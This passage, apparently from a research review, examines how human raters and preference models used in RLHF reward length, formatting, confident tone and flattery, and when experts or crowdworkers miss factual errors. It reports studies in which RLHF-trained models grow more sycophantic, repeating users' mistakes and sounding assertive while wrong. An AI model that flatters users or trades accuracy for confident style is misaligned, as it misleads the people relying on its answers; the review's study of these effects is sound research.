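Sharma and colleagues then used the Claude 2 preference model to select the best of N answers from a version of Claude 1.3, with N up to 32. As N increased, the selected answers became less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user suggested, or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same preference model, the language model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more feedback slanted towards the user's opinion of a text. The later theorem by Shapira and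 colleagues allows for this difference between the two methods, because the effect of a score depends on which answers the policy already writes.

The researchers also added an opening exchange to the conversation that the preference model scored, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. This consistently led the model to select less sycophantic answers, so it could evidently tell the answers apart better than its usual scores suggested.

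A harder test sampled 4,096 answers per misconception from a policy instructed to be sycophantic. An ideal selector, which picked a truthful answer whenever there was one, still returned sycophantic answers for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions. The Claude 2 preference model returned them for about 75%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the sample included a truthful answer but the preference model scored a sycophantic one higher.

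Later work limits how much sycophancy can be attributed to raters' choices. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open models from five families at successive stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every model with later training. That later training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as training on preferences, and Sharma and colleagues had already observed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Yao and colleagues also identify a second sycophantic behaviour with a different origin, so one explanation is unlikely to cover both.

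In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that researchers use five different working definitions of sycophancy and do not measure how people perceive the answers. The crowdworkers in the misconception test judged only which answer was better, not whether either seemed ingratiating.

### Preferences that differ between datasets

A regression on 23 chosen features can only detect preferences related to those features. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extract features automatically in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then re-expresses this difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature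 in words, based on pairs where it is strong, and another checks the description on new pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), also derives readable principles from preference data, by prompting a language model. Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their own method. Across seven datasets, their features achieved about two thirds of an ordinary preference model's improvement over chance. Where annotators wrote down their reasons, 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

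Several of the features concern confidence, and their effects differ in direction:

| Source of the comparisons | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Is definitive and unqualified | +8 |
| PRISM, with many contentious topics | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
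| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion | −14 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Depends on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

The first row combines honest uncertainty with evasion, so it doesn't clearly show that raters punish doubt. They may simply have wanted an answer. Movva and colleagues warn that a preference model could still learn to avoid all uncertainty, and they cite earlier evidence that training on this dataset increases overconfidence. Raters also differ in how much they like a supportive tone. Community Alignment's annotators favoured optimistic answers that left out criticism, while Reddit users favoured answers that stressed harms and drawbacks.

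None of these figures measures whether raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, because correctness might be the main influence on raters' choices there and embeddings probably don't capture correctness.

Movva and colleagues tested one effect by changing the data. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retrained a preference model. Its other scores did not measurably fall, and its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Since only the labels had changed, those votes must have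 caused much of the model's original failure on the safety questions.

### Length, formatting and tone on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry score to each from users' votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators tried to separate an answer's content from its style by adding terms for the difference between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. A model's score then estimates how well it would do if its answers matched its rivals' in length and formatting.

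Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, while none of the formatting terms exceeded 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation of the length difference, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of otherwise even contests. That effect seems modest, but controlling for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place on the leaderboard and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

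Movva and colleagues, by contrast, found that headings, lists and bold type raised an Arena answer's win rate by 19 points, even after controlling for length. One possible reason is that their regression doesn't control for which model wrote the answer. If better models also use more formatting, the regression attributes part of their advantage to formatting. LMSYS's regression attributes that part to the models' own scores.

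A later analysis by Arena also examined emoji and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. On average, neutral, factual answers lost to every other tone except negative, although the best tone depended on the request. Very negative answers narrowly beat neutral ones, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

These controls leave out refusals. Based on a reading of individual votes, Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributed GPT-4o-mini's wins over Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly to its distinctive lists and partly to Claude refusing too often. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on unsafe pairs and recalculated the rankings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 66% of votes.

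### How often raters agree

Raters' disagreements limit how well any model can predict their choices. According to Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, annotators in earlier preference datasets typically agreed with one another 60–75% of the time, and Quan's own agreed 74% of the time. Quan infers that at least 25% of the labels are noise, but the rate of disagreement is not the rate of error. Suppose that every pair has a better answer and each rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

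agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

An agreement rate of 75% then gives q = 85%, so 15% of labels are wrong. A rate of 60% gives q = 72%.

These values of q are also the highest accuracy a preference model could reach in predicting a new rater's choices, if raters come from the same pool and choose independently. The limit is lower if disagreement is concentrated in certain pairs. For example, if raters are unanimous on half of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they agree 75% of the time and no model can predict more than 75% of their choices. Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. If the raters agreed with one another as often, the limit would be at most about 75%, not far above the 71–72% that the regression and the large preference model achieved.

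Random disagreement between raters limits how accurately a model can predict individual choices, but it doesn't limit how truthful a policy can become, because it averages out over enough comparisons. High agreement doesn't guarantee truth either. If 90% of raters mistakenly prefer the same false answer, two raters chosen at random will agree 82% of the time.

Raters sometimes disagree because they weigh qualities differently. Quan divided 200 pairs of texts into two groups. For one group, three annotators chose the better text directly. For the other, they first scored five qualities, including readability and logic but not factual accuracy. They agreed more on the individual qualities than on the direct choices, and scoring the qualities first also raised agreement on the overall preference.

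### Ratings that change

The same rater can also give the same answer very different scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings do not express a stable preference. In the PRISM data, one annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers compared similar items rated by the same person and counted a gap of at least 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent. They found such gaps in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. One PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

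In 44 of the PRISM cases, the exchange was identical each time. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real opinion but had to give a number, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot from whatever seemed important at that moment. Most of the rest were signs of confusion about the task. They relied partly on the content of the exchanges to classify them, since a greeting gives little basis for a preference. The classification is therefore more an interpretation of the ratings than a measurement of what raters thought.

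In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that inconsistent ratings don't cancel out as random ones might. The remaining annotators were not necessarily right, however. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain some of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a preference model.

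The 18.6% comes from annotators who rated prompts for harm. They did not judge facts or choose between answers. Raters choosing between two explanations of a drug interaction without knowing the subject might also construct a preference on the spot, perhaps from the tone or layout, but neither dataset includes a test of this. Repeating the question might not reveal it, because a rater who always chooses the more confident explanation would give the same answer each time.

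### Confidence and quality

Raters may prefer confident answers because they like confidence, or because confident answers tend to be better. Suppose raters care only about correctness and always recognise it, and that 80% of confident answers and 50% of hesitant ones are correct (invented numbers). If raters compare a confident answer with a hesitant one, only the confident answer is correct in 40% of pairs, and only the hesitant one in 10%. In the other half, both are correct or both are wrong, and raters choose at random. They therefore choose the confident answer 65% of the time, even though they never consider confidence.

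Adding correctness to the regression separates its effect from that of confidence only if the researchers can measure correctness accurately. Suppose a language model labels each answer as correct or incorrect and is right 80% of the time. Among pairs where it gives both answers the same label, the confident answer still wins about 60% of the time, so a regression would give weight to confidence. The weight that Sharma and colleagues found for assertiveness may contain this error, because it depends on GPT-4's labels for truthfulness. They tested how sensitive the results were to known features by removing them one at a time, but this cannot rule out the influence of an unmeasured feature.

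When LMSYS left length out of its regression on the Arena data, lists had a coefficient of 0.111. With length included, the coefficient fell to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists came from their appearing in longer answers. LMSYS acknowledges that length may also reflect quality, since working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. If so, controlling for length removes some of the effect of quality as well as that of style.

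Movva and colleagues found that mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points in the Community Alignment dataset, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading the pairs, they concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A preference model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant.

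A preference model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the raters' choices. If confidence is easier to detect than correctness, the preference model may reward confidence even if it didn't influence the raters' choices, and the policy may learn to sound sure of everything. New comparisons can correct this if raters recognise the confident errors, but not if they like confidence for its own sake or use it to guess what is true. Researchers can test whether confidence itself influences raters by varying an answer's assertiveness while keeping its content the same.

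## Experiments with expert and non-expert raters

What makes one rater better than another depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes. Under "extension", raters apply the developer's wishes to cases the developer has no time to judge, so the best rater is the one who most often chooses as the developer would. Under "evidence", ratings are evidence about something independent of the developer, such as whether a statement is true or whether a community would find it offensive. Under "authority", raters' choices count because they make them as representatives of the public.

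Subject knowledge matters most when raters are judging a fact. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine. Whether it is offensive to repeat words from a popular song depends on community standards, so a representative sample of people is more useful than a panel of specialists. A developer deciding whether its assistant should sound excited or neutral may want raters who share its taste.

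The purpose also affects how developers should combine ratings. For factual questions, Coyne thinks a majority vote may be defensible because of Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority of independent judges is more reliable than any one of them. But the theorem applies only if each judge is right more than half the time. In the earlier invented example, raters chose the true answer only 42% of the time, so taking a majority of three made the result worse.

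Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI selected raters partly for agreement with its researchers and described the result as alignment to the researchers' own preferences. Anthropic's early work is closer to evidence, since its raters decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. OpenAI's raters gave one overall ranking. Anthropic compared harmful replies separately, but its raters still judged accuracy and tone together in a single choice about helpfulness. Coyne recommends collecting these judgements separately, from raters suited to each. The argument is conceptual and does not measure how well ordinary raters judge facts or how much better experts do.

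### Errors in assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) first measured how much different errors lower a text's overall rating. The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of these, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and another scored its overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then predicted the quality scores from the errors with a Lasso regression, which sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero.

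Six of the ten kinds of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's source text had much smaller weights. We can't tell from the regression whether the raters missed these errors or noticed them and didn't mind, because the error labels also came from crowdworkers. These crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), which may have made the weight on factual errors look smaller.

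Overall impressions also affected how crowdworkers judged facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked it as irrelevant and also as less factual, although they had been told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that people decide early on that a text is bad and then expect it to contain errors. Raters who had just checked a text for errors gave quality scores that followed the errors more closely than other raters' scores did.

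In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about style. Some told a model to sound cautious and uncertain, others to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the three authors, acting as experts, checked a sample of 300 texts for each kind of error. After excluding refusals, they found factual errors in the following shares of texts:

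| Style of the text | According to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported factual errors about three times as often in cautious texts as in assertive ones, while the authors found them half as often in cautious texts. The pattern was similar for misrepresentations of the source text, which crowdworkers reported in 2.6% of assertive texts and the authors in 19.3%.

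However, the hidden instructions affected length as well as tone. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers may therefore have missed more errors in assertive texts partly because there was more to check. The authors' figures are also rough, because 300 texts across five styles is only about 60 per style, too few to be sure that the assertive texts contained more errors. But the gap between the two groups on assertive texts is far too large to be chance. The authors knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

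Part of the gap may come from how the researchers combined the crowdworkers' answers. In the first experiment, each text had four raters, and the researchers took the most common answer, or the average in a tie. If the second experiment worked the same way, each rater independently spotted 30% of factual errors, and nobody raised a false alarm, the combined label would catch only 22% of errors, which is close to the actual rate for the uninstructed texts. By the same calculation, individual raters would have spotted about 55% of errors in cautious texts and 18% in assertive ones. Individual crowdworkers may therefore have spotted somewhat more errors than the table shows, but assertiveness still made a large difference.

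Complex vocabulary did not mislead crowdworkers in the same way. They reported factual errors at similar rates in simple and complex texts (5.1% and 4.4%), and the authors found somewhat fewer errors in the complex texts.

Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68 across texts, even though separate groups of people gave the two ratings. Assertiveness may make raters like an answer more, or a good answer may seem more assertive to them. The hidden instructions provide some evidence about cause. Telling a model to be assertive raised its quality ratings slightly, and telling it to be cautious produced the lowest ratings of any style. This suggests that crowdworkers marked down hesitation more than they rewarded extra confidence, though the cautious texts may also have been less useful.

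Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They consider this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. The models also differed in base model, size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. It does show that a model can earn high ratings without sounding especially assertive.

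### Long wrong answers and short correct ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, deliberately put errors into answers so they knew which ones were wrong. They chose 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge, such as how to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote twelve answers to each, about 100 or 50 words long, with various factual or language errors, and the researchers corrected any that did not follow its instructions. 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs. Another 20 people, whom the researchers call experts, compared a sample of 200 pairs. These experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions.

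The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that works like the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. Every version starts at 1000, and one with a lead of D points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a tie counts as half a win. Four of the twelve versions show how raters traded length against accuracy:

| Version of the answer | Rating by crowdworkers | Rating by experts |
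|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Long, several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |
| Short, several major factual errors | 937 | 832 |

When both answers are long, crowdworkers and experts both favour the correct one, which has an expected score of 59% from the crowdworkers' ratings and 83% from the experts'. But when the wrong answer is long and the correct one short, the crowdworkers favour the wrong answer, with an expected score of 58%, while the experts still favour the correct one, with 69%. Comparisons from the same crowdworkers could therefore make a policy more or less truthful, depending on whether its wrong answers tend to be longer than its correct ones.

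The false answer in the earlier invented example also won 58% of comparisons, so strong optimisation would amplify this preference in the same way. In a mixed pool, roughly three in ten raters would have to be experts for the correct answer to win most comparisons. This estimate is uncertain because each of the experts' ratings comes from only about 33 comparisons.

Wu and Aji asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which tested whether crowdworkers knew that the long answer was wrong but still preferred its detail. On accuracy alone, the crowdworkers rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with several major errors at 955, giving the correct answers an expected score of 51% against the flawed ones. The experts rated them at 1040 and 787, an expected score of 81%. Asking directly about accuracy, as Coyne recommends, was therefore not enough to make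 the crowdworkers notice the errors.

Yet some of these errors were easy to recognise without medical training. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and at least five hours of Netflix. The crowdworkers' problem was therefore probably inattention more than lack of knowledge. The interface made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, while the experts spent about two minutes on each. Wu and Aji gave both groups the same instructions, but the experts cost more to hire and may have taken the work more seriously.

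The abstract says that raters favour answers with factual errors over short or ungrammatical ones. This is true of the crowdworkers, who rated long answers with major factual errors slightly above ungrammatical ones. The experts rated the answers with major factual errors more than 200 points lower.

### Specialists and lay readers

People with relevant skills can also accept well-written mistakes. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. According to the technology news site ITC.ua, 52% of the answers contained misinformation. Participants who compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones favoured the human answers overall, but they preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked its misinformation 39% of the time.

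Participants who had failed to spot a wrong answer explained why they had believed it. ITPro's *ChatGPT gives wrong answers to programming questions* reports that seven of the twelve participants mentioned logical explanations and comprehensive, readable solutions. In other interviews, participants mentioned polite language and a textbook style. These are self-reports, but they fit what Hosking and colleagues found when they varied tone.

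*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that lay people considered AI answers as valid as doctors' answers, even when the AI answers had low accuracy. The researchers also had nine physicians rate the answers, six without knowing the source and three with the source labelled. Those who saw the labels judged the AI answers more harshly on accuracy and completeness. Specialists can thus bring their own bias, though nine physicians are too few to estimate its size. This bias would matter less in RLHF, where raters usually compare two answers from a model.

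Dietitians and mental health specialists also appear to judge answers differently from the general public. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), a language model acting as judge agreed with lay users' preferences 80% of the time in both fields, significantly more often than it agreed with the specialists. Telling the model to judge as an expert raised its agreement with specialists and reduced its agreement with lay users to 76%. The two groups seem to have valued different things, but agreement rates alone are not enough to determine which group was right more often.

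*Objection Overruled!* (2024) found that lay people who did not know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on it when it came from a language model than when it came from lawyers. The model's advice used more complex language, which may have made it more convincing. The task was also unfamiliar to the lawyers, who do not normally answer a legal problem in one paragraph. Willingness to act measures approval, and people who follow the model's advice are not necessarily making a mistake.

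Lawyers' judgments are not perfectly consistent either. *LEXam* (2025) had three legal experts score the same 50 answers to exam questions from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by about two points. That is enough agreement to tell a strong answer from a weak one, but the choice between two similar answers may depend on which lawyer makes it.

The sharpest contrast between experts and lay readers comes from a study of creative writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 writers with postgraduate training and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from a prompt, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons. After the researchers fine-tuned models on those authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing 62% of the time. The 131 lay judges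 preferred the AI writing in both conditions.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a similar split between 28 trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers. For text from prompted models, the trained readers favoured human writing about eight to one on quality, while the general readers on average favoured the AI text. The general readers barely agreed with one another on quality, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers.

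Raters can differ in taste without making a factual error, however. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) divides readers into two main types and finds that one of them, mostly lay readers, prioritises features such as readability and varied vocabulary. By Coyne's account, these readers are the right raters for a developer who wants stories that the public enjoys. If the developer wants to imitate an author's style faithfully, trained readers' judgements are probably better evidence. The studies of creative writing show that expertise changes preferences a great deal, but they can't show how much it improves judgements of truth.

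### Specialists who miss errors in their own fields

Even specialists can give inaccurate ratings in their own field. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested PhD-level specialists on "deep research" reports, which are long surveys that AI agents write by searching for and combining many sources. Each specialist had published as first author in their field, wrote six research questions about it, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The fields included control theory, public health and education.

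The researchers hid 143 test claims with known answers among the 621 that the specialists were given to check. They had made 120 of these false by changing a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification. The other 23 were narrow, true claims with a citation that the researchers had checked. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay. Working without AI assistance, they judged only 87 of the 143 correctly (60.8%).

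This score implies a high false positive rate, the share of false claims that raters accept. If the researchers scored each verdict as either supported or unsupported, the specialists made 56 mistakes, at most 23 of which could have been rejections of true claims. They would then have accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 false claims, a false positive rate of 28–47%.

Most of the hidden claims were false, so the 60.8% does not estimate how often the specialists would be right about ordinary claims. Only 27% of the test set's claims were unsupported once the deliberately altered ones were excluded. A specialist who accepted every true claim and 47% of false ones would score 61% on the hidden test, but 87% on the unaltered claims if natural errors were as easy to spot as the planted ones.

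The sample was also small, since fifteen reports at three per specialist implies only about five specialists. No lay raters took the same test, so the result does not show that expertise is useless. An informal pilot suggested that close knowledge helps. A researcher who specialised in reinforcement learning for language models took longer and made more mistakes when checking a report on how such models retrieve documents. Huang and colleagues also found that doctoral students were often better than more senior researchers at judging fine details, because they were more familiar with the recent literature.

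About a month after the annotation finished, the researchers showed the specialists the hidden claims and explained how they had made them. The specialists then agreed with the intended verdict on 99.3% of the claims. This suggests that they had trouble finding the errors but could recognise nearly all of them once they were pointed out, although they may have deferred to the researchers. In the pilot, a difficult claim could take hours to check, and people's attention declined over a long report. The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% when they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable AI fact-checkers.

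In the pilot, second annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first annotator. Their agreement made the labels look more reliable without making them more accurate.

Other specialists were openly unsure. *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) recruited people from 32 fields, each with formal education and at least three years' work experience, to check AI answers to their own questions. They could rate each sentence on a five-point scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect", and they rated just over half definitely correct. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that facts may be hard to judge confidently in a short time. In an ordinary comparison of two answers, a rater cannot record such doubt and may choose based on something easier to judge.

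Some of the confident verdicts may have been wrong too. Huang and colleagues ran their AI fact-checker on the ExpertQA claims and asked specialists to recheck a sample of its disagreements with the original labels, without telling them which verdict was the fact-checker's. The specialists often sided with the fact-checker. The dataset contains no written reasons for the original labels, so it is hard to tell whether the disagreements came from mistakes or differences in interpretation.

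### Knowledge, time, tools and incentives

"Expert" means something different in almost every one of these studies. Hosking and colleagues' experts were the authors themselves, Wu and Aji's were graduates, and Huang and colleagues' were specialists. The groups often differed in several ways at once, which makes it difficult to attribute better ratings to knowledge:

| Study | Knowledge | Time | Tools | Incentives |
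|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Crowdworkers compared with the authors | Differed, but not as a controlled condition | Crowdworkers told to search the web | Crowdworkers paid per pair, authors invested in the research |
| Wu and Aji | Differed in general education, not subject knowledge | At least 20 seconds for crowdworkers, about two minutes for experts | Not varied | Experts cost more |
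| Kabir and colleagues | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied |
| Chakrabarty and Dhillon | Differed in literary training | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Not varied, all judged their own field | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied |
| Huang and colleagues | Differed only informally, in the pilot | Specialists returned to the same claims in later rounds | AI fact-checkers added after the first round | Not varied, full pay depended on a hidden test |

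Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.60 to check two texts for errors, which came to a median of more than £13 an hour. A typical rater must therefore have spent less than three minutes on a pair, including any web searches. The instructions told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but every extra minute of checking lowered their hourly pay, so they may have had little reason to search.

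Legal evaluations can allow far more time. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had 51 lawyers evaluate legal work, encouraged them to keep each evaluation under 20 minutes, and let them skip tasks outside their expertise. An RLHF project that hired the same lawyers but allowed them two minutes per comparison would benefit much less from their knowledge. Time limits also make the later experiment by Wen and colleagues harder to interpret, because its evaluators had only a few minutes to check difficult answers.

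Incentives cannot explain every missed error either. The specialists in *DeepFact* had a financial reason to find errors and still missed many. Paying the crowdworkers in *Style Over Substance* for accuracy might have made them notice the ten cups of coffee, but it could not have taught them to recognise a subtle mistake in control theory. How much each cause matters therefore depends on the error. Careful reading is enough to catch absurd advice, and a search may be enough to catch a wrong date, but catching a reversed causal claim in a technical report may require a specialist with time to read the sources.

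None of these studies had experts and non-experts rate the same answers while varying time, tools and pay independently. Without such an experiment, nobody can tell how much of the experts' advantage a developer could get more cheaply by giving non-experts longer to check answers, or by paying them for errors they find. The studies show that a degree or job title poorly predicts how many false answers a rater will accept. Hidden questions with known answers, like those in *DeepFact*, measure this directly.

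## Tests of trained preference models

Testing raters on many versions of the same answer is slow and expensive, and their choices vary from day to day. A trained preference model gives the same text the same score every time, so researchers can change one feature of an answer without changing its content and measure how much the score changes. This avoids the main weakness of regressions on existing comparisons, where confidence, length and correctness vary together. If people also choose between the two versions, researchers can tell whether the preference model copied a bias from its raters, exaggerated it or acquired one they don't have.

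### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used 100 questions each to test five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many broad statements instead of a few specific ones). Questions for the first three came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that state an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they mostly used questions people had written about research on language processing.

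GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to add the feature. Rewriting also introduces small unrequested changes, so comparing the rewrite with the original would have mixed the effect of those changes with the effect of the feature. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the new version again to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Their content still differed in places. In the example for length, the short answer lists improvements to the heart, muscles and stress levels from exercise, while the long one adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a claim about cortisol.

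The researchers scored these pairs with four preference models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. Three crowdworkers also chose between the versions in each pair, except for the vagueness pairs. Those questions needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers voted instead.

On average, the preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but about 13% for structure. On average across the five features, the preference models moderately favoured responses with more of a feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people slightly disfavoured them (−0.12).

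Some of the 39.4% is noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75% on this measure. The crowdworkers averaged 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length, so their majority on any single pair was not much more reliable than chance, and even an ideal preference model would often have disagreed with it. The overall rate at which people chose each kind of answer is more reliable. For example, they preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, which is unlikely to be chance.

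### Copied, exaggerated or added

The source of a preference model's bias varies across the five features. People and preference models both favoured the structured version in about 90% of pairs, so the models seem to have copied this preference. The preference models favoured flattering answers slightly less often than people, who chose them about half the time. Three commercial language models tested as judges chose flattering answers more often than people did, 75–85% of the time. This matters to developers who use such models instead of people to label comparisons.

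The preference models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, although people mostly preferred the shorter one. Length was related to raters' choices in about the same way in a sample of 2,500 training comparisons as in the new votes, so the raters behind the training data don't appear to explain the difference. The preference models may have learned to favour length because longer answers in the training data tended to be better in other ways. They may also have inherited the preference from their base language models.

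When only one answer in a training pair used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In new pairs that showed the same answer with and without jargon, the preference models favoured the jargon version at a fairly similar rate, 47.5%, but people favoured it only 20.9% of the time. In ordinary data, jargon may appear in answers by better-informed models, and raters may choose these answers despite the jargon. A preference model trained on that data has no pairs that differ only in jargon, from which it could learn that people dislike it.

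Counting how often a preference model scores one version higher can make a bias copied from raters look exaggerated. When only one answer in a training pair was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. Given two otherwise identical answers, a preference model that learned this rate would score the structured one higher by ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. It would therefore favour structure every time, while still predicting that raters would do so only 65.5% of the time. Researchers can separate copying from exaggeration only by comparing the size of the score difference with the raters' votes, and Bharadwaj and colleagues compared only its direction. This problem can't explain the result for length, where people and preference models had opposite preferences.

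### Training against the features

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. They then trained the preference models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they mixed in 250 ordinary comparisons to keep the models from drifting too far from normal data.

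Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. For length it fell by 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 18 to a rise of 11. Disagreement rose by about 4 or 5 points for structure and sycophancy, though these changes could also be due to chance. Training on all the new pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together brought the preference models' choices closer to people's on all three.

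The rises for structure and sycophancy point to a problem with using human choices as the target. People favoured lists as much as the preference models did, and favoured flattery slightly more than the models did, so training against these features moved the models away from human choices. That is a failure if the aim is to predict approval, but for sycophancy it may be an improvement if the aim is truthfulness, because agreement with people is a good target only where they judge well. The experiment can't settle whether it is an improvement, because none of the five features concerns whether an answer is correct.

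The researchers checked for side effects on RewardBench, where scores hardly changed. They did not train a policy against the repaired preference models. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in the losing answer, which could teach a preference model to penalise technical terms even when a cardiologist asks the question.

### Hedges and emphatic certainty

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had earlier tested how a public preference model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, responds to expressions of confidence. They used questions about the capitals of countries and responses with 30 expressions that language models often produce, some plain ("It's …"), some emphatic ("I'm 100% certain it's …") and some hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's …"). In a separate experiment, people saw a question and only the opening words of a response, and decided whether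 to rely on it or look the answer up.

| Wording | Average score from the preference model | Share of people who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Emphatic | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 10% |

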